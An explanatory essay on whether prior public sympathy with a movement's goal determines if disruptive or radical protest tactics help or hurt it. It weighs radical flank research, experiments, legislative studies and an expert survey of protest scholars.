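# Prior public sympathy with a movement's goal and how it shapes reactions to radical tactics

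## The claim and the terms it depends on

Social movements often include people who block roads, occupy buildings or interrupt public events alongside people who lobby, petition and march. Researchers and activists have long argued over whether the disruptive people help or harm everyone else who wants the same thing. A common answer is that disruption helps a cause the public already favours and hurts one it does not.

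Many scholars of protest accept some form of this claim. In Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), a survey of 120 academics in sociology, political science and related fields, 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high public awareness and high support, such as climate change. Only 30% thought so for issues with high awareness but low support, such as opposition to vaccination. The claim is hard to test, partly because researchers have used "radical", "support" and "effective" in several senses.

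### Radical flanks and disruptive protest

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of its moderate groups. A radical flank effect is a change that the radical flank causes in the moderate groups' standing or success. It is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose, whatever happens to the radicals themselves. If most people come to detest a group of road-blockers, and a moderate organisation gains members as a result, the effect is still positive.

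In 1975, Jo Freeman used the term "radical flank" for the parts of the US women's liberation movement whose goals went beyond those of most other organisations (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015, *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*). The sociologist Herbert Haines then made the first systematic study of flank effects, on the American civil rights and Black Power movements, measuring them mainly by outside funding of moderate organisations. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines treats "radical" as a relative term that depends on how much legitimacy outside audiences grant to a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics, and their judgements change. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's book on civil rights, repeats the book's point that people once considered even the NAACP radical, although it later represented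 the movement's mainstream.

Chenoweth and Schock distinguish three ways a group can be radical: in its methods, in how much change it seeks, and in its rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise. It can be radical in one way but not another. A group might sit down on a motorway to ask for better home insulation, or hand out polite leaflets calling for the end of private property. Tactics are methods, so radical methods need the most careful definition.

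Disruptive protest is nonviolent action that breaks rules or interrupts ordinary life, such as a road blockade or a sit-in. Violent protest directly harms people or property. Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues (2023) call disruptive protest "nonnormative nonviolent" in *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, a review of protest research. They use "normative" for the petitions, rallies and peaceful marches that most people accept as ordinary politics.

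Papers define violence differently. Shuman and colleagues' definition includes wrecking an unattended digger, but Chenoweth and Schock's doesn't, because they count only harm or threats to people. "Radical flank" often means a violent one. In two experiments in *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), fictional radicals injured a security guard in one story and vandalised a mayor's house in the other. Reactions to these acts may be a poor guide to reactions to a sit-in.

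### The goal, the demand and the group

Goal sympathy is how far a person agreed with what a movement wants before seeing its tactics. A sympathiser is a member of the public with high goal sympathy, and a resistant observer is one with low goal sympathy. This definition is ambiguous because "what a movement wants" may refer to a broad goal, such as limiting climate change, or to a specific demand, such as a ban on new oil fields. A person may agree with both and still dislike the group making the demand.

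A British voter in the summer of 2023 might have worried about climate change, thought the country still needed new North Sea oil, and strongly disliked Just Stop Oil, a group that used disruptive protest to oppose all new fossil fuel projects. This voter would have supported the climate movement's broad goal but rejected both the group and its demand.

In a YouGov poll of 2,069 adults for a University of Bristol research project (2023), 82% called climate change very or fairly important and 68% disapproved of Just Stop Oil, so at least half of the respondents must have done both. Opinion was split on banning new oil and gas developments in the North Sea. Among people who had voted Labour in 2019, 49% supported a ban and 26% opposed it, while among Conservative voters 16% supported it and 63% opposed it.

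The gap between support for the goal and support for the demand remained in March 2026, when Ipsos' *Deepening concerns over energy prices and imports* found that 69% of Britons supported investment in renewable energy and 48% supported more licences for North Sea drilling. The gap between support for the goal and support for the group can be just as wide. YouGov's *But what forms of climate protest would the public find acceptable?* reports views on the prison terms of between 20 months and two years given to two Just Stop Oil activists for throwing soup over a Van Gogh painting. Even among people who thought the government was doing too little about climate change, 58% considered the sentences about right or too soft.

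So whether a researcher counts someone as a sympathiser depends on the question asked. Dasch and colleagues measured sympathy with general statements about the environment, such as the claim that over-consumption seriously endangers humankind and life on Earth. Nearly half the participants in their British experiment were conservatives, yet only 6.8% of the sample scored at or below the midpoint of the scale, which left too few resistant observers for a good test. The fictional protesters in that experiment wanted a university to keep its sustainable catering, and a question about catering would probably have divided people more evenly. Shuman and colleagues note that other researchers use political ideology as a stand-in for sympathy. This measure is looser still, because it would count our climate-worried Conservative as an opponent of climate action.

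### Two versions of the claim

People who agree that prior sympathy matters may mean different things. In the observer-level version of the claim, sympathisers and resistant observers react differently to the same protest. In the issue-level version, disruption helps popular causes and hurts unpopular ones. The key variable in this version is issue-level support, the share of the public that favours the goal in polls. The academics in the Apollo survey judged the issue-level version.

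The observer-level version of the claim can hold when the issue-level version fails, even though a popular cause is simply one with many sympathisers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disruption raises support by two points among sympathisers and lowers it by two points among resistant observers. A cause with 70% sympathisers then gains 0.8 points on average, and a cause with 30% sympathisers loses 0.8, as the issue-level version predicts. Now suppose that disruption leaves sympathisers' support unchanged and raises resistant observers' support by two points. The popular cause gains 0.6 points and the unpopular one gains 1.4. Sympathisers and resistant observers still react differently, as the observer-level version predicts, but the unpopular cause gains more, contrary to the issue-level version.

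That second pattern is plausible. Shuman, Saguy and colleagues argue in *Disrupting the System Constructively* that disruptive protest can build support for concessions among people who resist change. Dasch and colleagues add in their summary of that work that the effect did not extend to sympathisers.

The arithmetic also depends on resistant observers behaving alike whatever the people around them think, which is doubtful. Shuman and colleagues describe a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests in which conservatives living near a mixture of nonviolent and violent protest became more supportive of the movement's policy goals, but only in relatively liberal counties. If that is right, a person's reaction depends on both their own views and those of the people around them.

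Popular causes could also gain from disruption without anyone changing sides. Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol who took part in the Apollo survey, said that public opinion sometimes already favours a movement's demands, and that the important thing then is to draw attention to the mismatch between opinion and policy. The issue-level version of the claim might therefore be true even if a survey found no change in the views of sympathisers or resistant observers.

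Comparing movements is also a risky way to infer the effect of public sympathy. Climate action and opposition to vaccination differ in popularity, but also in expert backing, who opposes them and what governments could do about them. If disruption worked for one and failed for the other, any of these differences might be the reason.

Some evidence falls between the levels. Shuman and colleagues cite a study of civil rights sit-ins that measured resistance by each county's vote on segregation and found sit-ins effective even where 58% had voted for it. They read this as a sign that disruption can work on resistant audiences. It may, but county totals don't show whether the 58% softened their support for segregation or the other 42% became bolder.

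### What counts as helping

A protest can help or hurt a cause in several respects, and a study usually covers only a few of them:

- liking for the radical group, usually from approval questions;
- support for the moderate groups, which is where radical flank effects appear;
- support for the goal, whether the broad aim or a specific policy;
- salience, meaning how much attention and priority people give the issue, as distinct from which side they take;
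- willingness to join a protest or, in some studies, to donate;
- policy, meaning what governments or companies actually do.

Many psychologists also measure identification, the feeling of being similar to the protesters or on their side. They mostly treat it as a step toward joining or supporting a group.

The same protest can do well on one measure and badly on another. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment by Nylund and colleagues in which extreme climate protests reduced support for the movement but raised concern about climate change. Critics and defenders of such protests could both cite this experiment accurately. Moderates can also benefit from radicals who are unpopular, according to a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen that the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* summarises.

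Backfire here means a fall in support for the goal itself, not only for the group that protested. The Nylund experiment found that protest harmed the movement, but the rise in concern is hardly a sign of backfire. The survey of academics that the research group Social Change Lab worked on with Apollo used the term more broadly. Its questions, given in Social Change Lab's *An expert survey on social movements and protest*, defined "backfire" as any overall negative consequence, including a lower chance of getting a policy through. "Effective" meant bringing about overall positive outcomes, which for climate protest meant lower greenhouse gas emissions. The 69% were therefore making a judgement about emissions, and an opinion poll taken after a blockade is only indirect evidence about that. Chenoweth and Schock complain that research on flanks has often counted money and attention for a movement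 as if they were the change it wanted.

### What it takes to show that sympathy matters

A moderator is a variable that changes the size or direction of an effect. Goal sympathy would be a moderator if, for example, a protest's effect on support for the moderates were larger among sympathisers than among resistant observers, or went in opposite directions in the two groups.

To show that prior sympathy changes the effect of radical tactics, researchers need a single test of the difference between the effect among sympathisers and the effect among resistant observers. Statisticians call this a test for an interaction. Finding a statistically significant effect in one group but not the other is not enough, as Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) explain in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning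 that a result at least that large would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect. Two groups can have almost the same effect, with one result falling just inside this cut-off and the other just outside because the data are noisier. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers ran a test for an interaction in only 29% of the studies where they could have.

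In the American experiment by Dasch and colleagues, 305 of the 455 participants read about a peaceful anti-fracking group that appeared beside either another peaceful group or a violent one. The other 150 read about two violent groups. Among sympathisers, appearing beside a violent group raised support for the peaceful group by about half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.019). Among resistant observers, there was no detectable change (p = 0.899). The direct test of whether the effect differed with sympathy was not statistically significant (p = 0.107). Each extra point of sympathy went with an extra gain of 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.33. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that sympathy moderated the peaceful group's gain, but it doesn't rule this out either, because detecting a difference between two effects generally takes far more participants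 than detecting one effect of similar size.

Goal sympathy is what people thought of the goal before they saw the tactics, and seeing a protest might change how much sympathy they report. Dasch and colleagues asked about it after participants had read the article. Average sympathy did not differ significantly between the versions of the story, which is reassuring, but measuring it beforehand would be better. Even a significant interaction would not prove that sympathy was the cause. Researchers can randomly assign people to read about a protest, but not to care about the environment, and people who care may differ in other ways, such as age, which was correlated with sympathy in this experiment.

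Testing the issue-level version means comparing causes rather than people. An experiment that shows 2,000 participants a climate blockade and an animal rights blockade can estimate the effect of each quite precisely, but it samples only two causes. To find out whether popularity explains the difference between the two effects, researchers would need similar estimates for many causes, from the widely loved to the widely disliked.

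## Why existing sympathy might soften or sharpen the reaction

A disruptive protest can change how people feel about the protesters, what they think of the rest of the movement, how much attention they pay to the issue, and what they would concede to end the disruption. Existing sympathy could affect all of these, but some of the mechanisms below give unpopular causes more to gain than popular ones.

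### Identification with the protesters

Disruptive protest tends to make people identify less with the protesters and support them less. In the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), participants supported movements less when members blocked highways, vandalised property or did other things that people see as harmful or highly disruptive. In five of the six, they also supported the movement's central cause less, which is backfire in the strict sense. Three of the experiments suggested a sequence in which participants judged the action immoral, then felt less emotional connection to the movement, then identified with it less, and therefore supported it less.

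Theory alone can't settle whether sympathisers or opponents will lose more identification with a movement after a disruptive protest. Someone who had half considered joining a group of animal rights activists can feel more distant from them after they block a road, while someone who already thought they were cranks has little identification left to lose. That alone would make disruption hurt popular causes more than unpopular ones. But sympathisers also have a reason to be forgiving, because they share the protesters' sense of what is at stake. In these experiments the effects were largely independent of people's ideology and earlier views on the issue, so neither tendency was clearly stronger. An equal loss of identification among everyone would hurt popular and unpopular causes alike, so any benefit of disruption to popular causes must come from something other than identification.

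### Contrast and guilt by association

Moderate groups might gain support even as radical ones lose it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two opposite possibilities. The first is contrast, in which a group that holds marches looks reasonable compared with one that smashes windows. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more with the marchers. The second is guilt by association, in which people's dislike of the window-smashers spreads to everyone who shares their goal.

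In their own experiments, which placed a radical group beside a moderate one, the results favoured contrast and did not differ between supporters of different political parties. They warn that the design may have encouraged contrast, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which invites comparison. People who hear about the groups weeks apart may blur them together. Outside the laboratory, moderates can also disown the radicals, and opponents of the movement can insist that the groups are all the same.

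Prior sympathy could determine whether people contrast a movement's moderates with its radicals or lump them together. A sympathiser probably knows the movement well enough to tell Greenpeace from Just Stop Oil, but a resistant observer may have learned about both from a newspaper that dislikes them. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found the term "eco-zealots" in 32% of the *Daily Mail* articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil over about two years, used as a synonym for climate activists. A reader who learns to call all climate activists zealots is unlikely to think better of Greenpeace after a road blockade. If sympathisers contrast the two groups and resistant observers lump them together, radicals should help moderates in a popular movement and hurt them in an unpopular one.

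There is some evidence for this in Germany. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments about Fridays for Future, which mostly held authorised demonstrations, and Last Generation, which blocked roads without warning and vandalised property. A language model classified how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future. When news outlets had published more about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, readers' comments in left-leaning outlets became more favourable to Fridays for Future and comments in right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Both changes are relative to what coverage of Fridays for Future itself predicted.

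This fits only loosely with the idea that sympathy determines whether contrast or guilt by association occurs. Even in the left-leaning outlets, 60% of comments were unfavourable to Fridays for Future, so many of the commenters were not sympathisers. And when Mayrhofer and colleagues looked at the cumulative coverage of Last Generation, the relative gain in left-leaning comments became a relative loss.

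### Persuasion, attention and numbers

Protesters cannot persuade people who already agree with them. Just Stop Oil had limited success in raising the British public's awareness of climate change, which Berglund and colleagues point out was already very high. A cause with 80% support has at most 20% of the public left to win over, and those people have probably heard the arguments. A cause with 20% support has far more people to win over, though many of them may be hostile. Unpopular causes can therefore gain more support through persuasion, which is the reverse of what the usual claim predicts.

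Sympathisers' lack of room to become more supportive also affects survey results. Someone who gives the most supportive answer to a question about climate policy before a protest can only give the same answer or a less supportive one afterwards. A survey of sympathisers may therefore miss most of the gains in support while recording every loss.

People who already agree about an issue can still start paying more attention to it. Many voters favour cleaner air or better treatment of farm animals but never contact a politician about either, and a protest might turn that passive agreement into a priority. Disruption does attract attention. Berglund and colleagues found that British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil more often than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. In July 2023, when its activists interrupted Wimbledon and other events, 427 sports articles mentioned climate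 change, compared with a monthly average of 157 between 2021 and 2024.

It is unclear how much of this attention was about the climate. The database that Berglund and colleagues used classified the Just Stop Oil articles most often as civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action. Still, they conclude that the group helped make new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and forced politicians to talk about them.

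Attention can rouse opponents as well as sympathisers, so its effect may depend on how many there are of each. In an invented example, a public of 1,000 people contains 700 sympathisers and 300 opponents. A road blockade leads 10% of the sympathisers to treat the issue as a priority, drives a different 4% of them away from the cause, and stirs 10% of the opponents into working against it. That is 70 sympathisers who prioritise the issue, 28 who leave the cause, and 30 opponents who work against it. For a second cause with 300 sympathisers and 700 opponents who react at the same rates, the figures are 30, 12 and 70.

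| Invented example | 700 sympathisers, 300 opponents | 300 sympathisers, 700 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathisers who make the issue a priority | 70 | 30 |
| Sympathisers lost | 28 | 12 |
| Opponents who become active | 30 | 70 |
| Balance (first row minus the other two) | +12 | −52 |

The popular cause has a net gain of 12 people and the unpopular one a net loss of 52, even though sympathisers of the two causes reacted identically, and so did opponents. The issue-level version of the claim can therefore be true simply because one cause has more sympathisers to rouse. At these rates a cause needs 62.5% support to break even, so even one with a 55% majority would lose more people than it gained.

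The result also depends heavily on how many sympathisers the blockade drives away. If it drives away 15% instead of 4%, the popular cause loses 105 supporters and activates only 70, and its balance falls from +12 to −65. Greater popularity would not help, because the protest now drives away three sympathisers for every two it activates. The cause would still have 595 people on its side, so a newspaper could truthfully report that most of the public still agreed with the protesters.

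Counting everyone equally is questionable, because a sympathiser who quietly changes their mind may matter less than one who starts visiting their representative's office. If only newly active people count, the popular cause gains 40 and the unpopular one loses 40, whichever rate of loss we use. Whether disruption helps popular causes therefore depends on how many sympathisers it drives away and how much each passive sympathiser counts.

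### Whether protest amplifies public opinion

Politicians' attention may matter more than the public's. A legislator may know that most voters want stronger environmental laws and still assume that few of them will notice if the legislature does nothing. Protest can correct that assumption. The sociologist Jon Agnone used the term "amplification" for this effect, in which public opinion influences legislation more when there is more protest.

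Agnone tested the idea on US environmental law. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes an early version of the study, which covered 406 environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. Public opinion alone had little effect on them. In Agnone's words, lawmakers "don't do anything unless people start protesting". Each protest in a year was associated with about 2.2% more environmental bills. In the final version, published in 2007 with data up to 1998, each protest raised the likelihood of environmental legislation by 1.2%, according to Grist's *Where does our power originate*, an article urging environmentalists to protest more. The study remains popular with supporters of disruption and features in the *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) by the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate campaigns.

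If Agnone is right, protest should help most when the public already favours the cause, because it gives politicians a reason to act on opinions they would otherwise ignore. An unpopular cause has little favourable opinion to amplify. But Agnone studied only environmentalism, which most Americans said they supported, so the study doesn't show what protest does for a cause that most people reject. It also grouped marches with sit-ins and boycotts, so its results may reflect peaceful crowds as much as disruption. In the early version of the study, other factors mattered far more than protest. A bill had a 75% better chance of passing when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and was more than 200% more likely to pass in a congressional election year.

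*The public, the protester, and the bill* (Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters, 2020) was a much broader test and had less encouraging results. It compared protest, opinion polls and legislation on 12 issues in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, using data from between 1974 and 2011. Legislatures gave more of their agenda to issues that the public called important, but not to issues that people protested about. Across all the issues together, protest did not detectably amplify the influence of public opinion. There was amplification for education, housing and unemployment, but not for the environment, the issue on which Agnone had based the case for amplification.

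This is the best reply to Agnone, but the two studies do not measure quite the same thing. Bernardi and colleagues used polls that ask people to name the country's most important problem, which measure an issue's salience but not which side people take. The study also holds public priorities constant, so it would miss any protest that worked by first making the public care more. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible.

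*Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007) measured which side people took and compared protest by the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements with later government policy between 1975 and 1995. Protest alone did not move policy in the direction any of the movements wanted. For the ecology movement, protest combined with favourable public opinion did not predict higher environmental spending either. Spending rose only when politicians were also making supportive public statements. Antinuclear protest combined with favourable opinion was associated with lower nuclear energy production, although the evidence for this was weaker.

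Giugni advises caution because most of these combined tests use only 16 yearly observations, with no controls for other influences. Even so, the ecology result suggests that a popular cause may need allies in government before protest helps it much, a condition the usual claim leaves out. It also suggests another way to read Agnone's finding, since the early version showed that Democratic control of Congress mattered much more than any single protest.

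### Pressure on opponents to concede

Some people may support a concession because they want the disruption to stop, even if they don't like the protesters or agree with them. Conservatives' support for policy changes increased after the partly violent Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. In a summary by the University of Groningen (2022), the psychologist Eric Shuman explained that people will accept policy changes so that life can return to normal, and added that prejudice did not diminish.

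This mechanism is central to *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, the review by Shuman and colleagues. They argue that researchers disagree about disruption partly because they study different audiences and outcomes. They therefore sort the research by the type of protest, whether the audience was sympathetic or resistant, and whether the outcome was mobilisation or policy change. Mobilisation covers joining a protest, being willing to join and expressing support for it. Policy change covers public support for a new policy and its adoption.

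Their main conclusion is that peaceful, conventional protest works best for mobilising sympathisers, while disruption can move resistant observers towards policy concessions. Sympathisers usually want the policy already, so the movement needs them to participate. A legal march makes that easy because newcomers can identify with the marchers and run little risk of being arrested or of their friends taking them for extremists. Resistant observers are unlikely to join anything, and they can ignore a march more easily than a blockade.

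People who want the blockade to end may call for the police. Shuman and colleagues argue that protesters therefore need to seem willing to stop if they get what they asked for. The researchers' experiments support this idea of "constructive disruption". A movement with both radicals and moderates might achieve the same thing if the radicals cause the trouble and the moderates offer a deal to end it.

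Some of the studies in the review fit this pattern well. In one experiment on climate protest, the peaceful version increased support the most, but only among Democrats and independents. In another study, opinion moved against Donald Trump's ban on travel from several Muslim-majority countries after protesters occupied airports and blocked roads. The change was greatest among people who identified strongly as American, whom Shuman and colleagues class as more resistant. That study had no peaceful protest for comparison, so it cannot show that the disruption caused the change.

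All this counts against the simple claim that disruption works best where sympathisers are plentiful. If the 10% of opponents who react to the blockade in the invented example supported a concession instead of working against the cause, the popular cause would end up 72 people ahead and the unpopular one 88 ahead, because the unpopular cause has more opponents to pressure.

The simple claim might still hold if pressure stops working once resistance is strong enough. Research on civil rights sit-ins found that they were least effective at changing policy in the counties where the vote for segregation had been extremely high. Punishing protesters may also be politically easier when few people share their goal. A government facing a blockade can offer a concession or pass a harsher protest law, and the law probably loses it fewer votes when most of the public wants neither the policy nor the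 blockade. Berglund and colleagues note that several countries have introduced stricter protest laws in response to climate activism.

Shuman and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary. Some studies found that peaceful protest mobilised people better whatever their politics. Evidence for disruption was stronger where the movement kept a nonviolent element, and more mixed where protest was wholly violent. Most of the research comes from Western democracies. The two categories of outcome are also broad, and a rise in public support for a law is very different from its adoption.

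The most serious limitation the review acknowledges is that few studies have measured mobilisation and policy change together. If one study finds that marches bring sympathisers onto the streets, and another finds that blockades make opponents more willing to accept a new law, the two differ in tactic, audience and outcome. Blockades might also raise sympathisers' support for the law, but a study could detect this only if it asked them and their support was not already at the top of the scale. The review gives good reason to doubt that disruption is useless on resistant observers, but weaker reason to think that it works better on them than on sympathisers.

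### Whether majority support is the right measure

Berglund and colleagues describe some scholars of climate activism who think the argument about public sympathy focuses on the wrong question. These scholars argue that disruption works by making it worse for decision-makers to resist the activists' demands than to concede, so majority support is the wrong measure. Many popular policies, such as higher taxes on the rich, fail to become law in the United States, and movements have sometimes won without majority support. In this view, a movement needs a committed minority that can keep up the pressure, and it needs to choose a vulnerable target that can grant its demands.

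Their favourite example is the campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, in the spring of 1963. Protesters in an earlier campaign in Albany, Georgia, had marched on city hall without success, and Martin Luther King Jr. concluded that they should have focused on the shops. In Birmingham, organisers combined mass marches with sit-ins and a boycott of downtown businesses, some of which lost as much as half their sales. After five weeks the city's leading businessmen agreed to desegregate and made the politicians accept it. One of them, the property owner Sidney Smyer, explained that "I'm still a segregationist" but "I'm not a damn fool". Smyer conceded without becoming a sympathiser, much as Shuman's account of resistant observers would predict, but he also had the power to deliver the concession.

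For climate protest, this implies that blocking a commuter road burdens people who cannot cancel an oil licence, whether or not they care about the climate. A daily picket that drives away a bank's customers might do more, even though it is legal and few people outside the bank would notice it. Giugni cites an older study by Schumaker that fits this advice. It found that disruptive tactics were more effective when the conflict stayed between the protesters and their target, and less likely to succeed when the public became involved. But if public involvement can hurt a campaign, protesters still have a reason to care what the public thinks.

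Birmingham is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is one famous success and differed from Albany in more than the choice of target. Police in Birmingham used dogs and fire hoses on protesters, while police in Albany avoided such conspicuous violence. Birmingham was also not a clean test of nonviolent disruption, since riots after a series of bombings helped strengthen the businessmen's support for the agreement. In a 1964 poll, 74% of Americans thought that mass demonstrations were more likely to hurt the cause of racial equality. People who say that the civil rights movement succeeded without public support also cite this poll, but the question was about tactics, not whether the Civil Rights Act should pass.

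The strongest general reason to think public sympathy matters is that many demands need a law, and legislators have to win elections. In the four countries that Bernardi and colleagues studied, legislatures followed the public's priorities and mostly ignored protest. But the study counted protests without measuring how much each one harmed businesses or officials, so a few damaging boycotts could have mattered a lot without showing up in the results. John F. Kennedy also proposed the civil rights bill while expecting it to lose the Democrats votes, which suggests that politicians don't only follow opinion. Public sympathy probably matters less when a company can grant the demand itself, as Birmingham's shopkeepers could when they desegregated their lunch counters. It should matter more when the demand is for a national law, because voters can punish politicians for passing it and a later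 government can repeal it.

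## What protest scholars expect for popular and unpopular causes

In the Apollo survey, 120 academics assessed how effective disruptive protest might be for four kinds of issue, which differed in public awareness and support. Besides climate change and opposition to vaccination, the examples were traffic safety, which had low awareness but high support, and the farmed animal movement, which had low awareness and low support.

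The scholars were much more divided over farmed animals than over climate change. Social Change Lab, which ran the survey with Apollo Academic Surveys, reports that 48% thought disruption would be effective for an issue like farmed animals and 42% thought it would be ineffective. Apollo's headline results leave out traffic safety, but the full results include individual answers from 22 respondents who commented on this question. Eleven of them thought disruption would be effective for an issue like traffic safety, eight thought it would be ineffective and three expected no overall effect.

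| Share who thought disruption effective | High support | Low support |
|---|---|---|
| High awareness | Climate change: 69% of all respondents, 16 of 22 commenters | Anti-vaccination: 30% of all respondents, 10 of 22 commenters |
| Low awareness | Traffic safety: 11 of 22 commenters | Farmed animals: 48% of all respondents, 12 of 22 commenters |

The commenters favored disruption more than the full sample did on the three other issues, especially anti-vaccination, so half may be too high an estimate for traffic safety.

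### Awareness as well as support

When awareness was high, support made a large difference to what the scholars expected. Eleven of the 22 commenters rated disruption more effective for climate change than for anti-vaccination, ten gave both the same rating, and one rated it less effective. When awareness was low, support seemed to make no difference. Seven commenters rated disruption more effective for traffic safety than for farmed animals, seven rated it less effective, and eight gave both the same rating.

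Scholars also expected more from disruption for an unpopular cause when few people had thought about it (48%) than when everyone knew about it (30%). The usual claim is therefore too broad to describe their views. They thought a well-known cause needs public support before disruption is likely to help, but many thought an obscure cause might gain from disruption without that support.

This is a lot to infer from four examples, and traffic safety is an odd one. Pamela Oliver, a University of Wisconsin sociologist, struggled to imagine any issue with high support but low awareness. Her best guess was that people might want something, such as safer streets, without knowing which policies affect it. People can also know about an issue without knowing about a particular demand. Louisa Parks of the University of Trento thought disruption was somewhat effective for both well-known issues because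 it can draw attention to more radical ideas that fewer people have considered, such as giving up cars and flying.

### Reasons for and against the claim

Colin Davis, who made the point about the mismatch between opinion and policy, defended the claim most clearly. People often say they agree with climate activists' cause but not their methods, and Davis thought disruption could help the climate cause by turning public conversation to it. If most people know about a cause and oppose it, public discussion won't help it and may well harm it. Davis expected disruption to have no overall effect for farmed animals, because most people resist thinking about factory farming at all.

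Some other scholars also agreed that disruption attracts attention but reached the opposite conclusion. Michelle Beyeler of the University of Zurich rated disruption as highly effective for farmed animals and highly ineffective for climate change. Beyeler reasoned that disruption is very good at raising awareness but may turn bystanders against the cause. An obscure movement needs awareness and has little support to lose, whereas the climate movement is already well known and could lose a lot of support. Colin Beck of Pomona College also thought disruption might backfire when the public is already sympathetic.

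Two respondents disagreed about the climate movement in Australia. Winnifred Louis of the University of Queensland believed that disruption had slowed climate action there, because hostile media used it to discredit the movement. An anonymous respondent thought that Australians supported climate action enough that most disruptive protests helped the movement more than they hurt it, but that this might not be true in European countries with less support. Both knew that climate action was popular in Australia, so they must have disagreed about how disruption affects a popular cause.

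Eight of the 22 commenters thought disruption was effective for all four kinds of issue. One of them, Matthew Williams of Loyola University Chicago, argued that movements lack institutional power and usually have to disrupt institutions' routines to pressure the people who have it. Kevin Gillan of the University of Manchester thought public support mattered, but he gave an example that fits Williams's argument. Activists who destroyed genetically modified crops probably contributed to Europe's moratorium on such foods, a decision that was somewhat insulated from public opinion. Gillan doubted that the direct action would have been enough without the technical and legal arguments going on at the same time. Destroying crops is violent protest as defined here, so the example is a weak guide to the effects of road blockades.

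### Effective and likely to backfire

Later in the survey, 45% of respondents agreed that disruptive climate protests backfire. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% must have thought both that disruption works for issues like climate change and that disruptive climate protests backfire.

Social Change Lab's explanation is that some disruptive tactics are very good at winning attention or support while others only do damage. Consistent with this explanation, respondents generally expected better results from protests against the institutions responsible for the harm, and 90% thought nonviolent climate protests aimed at the government were at least somewhat effective.

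The question was also ambiguous. Oliver was unsure whether it was about a protest's net effect or only about whether there would be any backlash, and thought there was always some. A respondent who read it the second way could agree that disruption backfires and still think it worthwhile. Similarly, Oliver thought radical flanks generally help moderates win but sometimes create a backlash instead.

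A protest can also lose support for specific demands while gaining more in awareness, as happened in a study described by the University of Copenhagen (2025). Parks thought a protest that backfires in the short term might still lead to cultural change later, and The Ecologist's *The impact of protest* describes research in which the early backlash against an animal rights protest did not last.

Some answers may not have been predictions. James Hamilton of the University of Georgia thought that social movements depend too much on context for general questions, and gave uniform answers to make that point, choosing "somewhat effective" for all four kinds of issue and "somewhat agree" for every statement about backfire, including the one that non-disruptive protests cause it. Those answers count towards both the 69% and the 45%.

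### The answers on animal advocacy

Only 40 respondents answered the optional questions about animal advocacy. A much larger share of them thought disruptive animal advocacy protests could backfire than had thought so about climate protests, and 45% said polarisation over animal advocacy was unavoidable. Benjamin Duke of the University of Leicester somewhat disagreed that disruptive climate protests backfire but strongly agreed that disruptive animal advocacy protests do.

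The wording of Apollo Academic Surveys' *Expert survey on social movements and protest* (2023) may have encouraged these answers, which would make them weaker evidence than they first appear that scholars expect disruption to hurt unpopular causes. Just before the animal questions, respondents read that the issue had much lower salience than climate change and less support. As evidence of low support, the questionnaire cited the 37.1% of Swiss voters who had backed a ban on factory farming, a share the survey's organisers thought was probably higher than in many countries. It invited respondents who weren't experts on animal advocacy to judge from this context and from comparisons with the climate movement. Anyone who already believed that disruption hurts unpopular causes could therefore predict a backfire without knowing anything about animal protests.

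In the few written comments, one respondent said that breaking into farms to photograph suffering animals seemed to work, while blockades and property damage did not. The same person said that releasing animals from fur farms caused a very strong backlash even among otherwise sympathetic people, partly because escaped mink eat birds. Another thought polarisation would help the movement, because people on the left would come to see humane treatment of animals as part of their identity. If these respondents are right, the tactic and the observer's politics could matter as much as the cause's overall popularity.

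### How far to trust the survey

Social Change Lab began with a list of about 100 academics who either edited leading journals or had written papers it considered high quality. Just over half replied, and it asked them to send the survey to two or three others. Probably more than half of the 120 respondents therefore came through colleagues, who may well share their views. Social Change Lab's founder, James Özden, had previously been involved with the disruptive groups Extinction Rebellion and Animal Rebellion, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups. Someone with other sympathies might have chosen different academics.

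This could easily have made the scholars look too optimistic about disruption in general. In a separate question that didn't mention public support, 69% called the strategic use of nonviolent disruption quite or very important to a movement's success, the highest rating for any tactical factor in the survey. But if the scholars simply favored disruption, the figures would be higher for all the issues, which would not explain why the figure was 39 points higher for climate change than for anti-vaccination.

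The respondents' politics might explain some of that gap. "Effective" meant bringing about positive outcomes, so a scholar who thinks that vaccines save lives might call an anti-vaccination blockade ineffective because its success would be a bad outcome. The questionnaire also asked about respondents' political views and past activism, so the organisers could check whether the gap was smaller among scholars who were less left-wing or had been less active.

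Some respondents, however, recognised the success of movements they disliked. Asked about the most successful movement of the past 20 years, Eric Selbin of Southwestern University wanted to name Black Lives Matter but thought opponents of vaccination had done better in the short term. Oliver named an alliance of right-wing movements in the United States. Neither answer was about disruption in particular, but both make it less likely that the 30% simply reflected dislike of the anti-vaccination movement.

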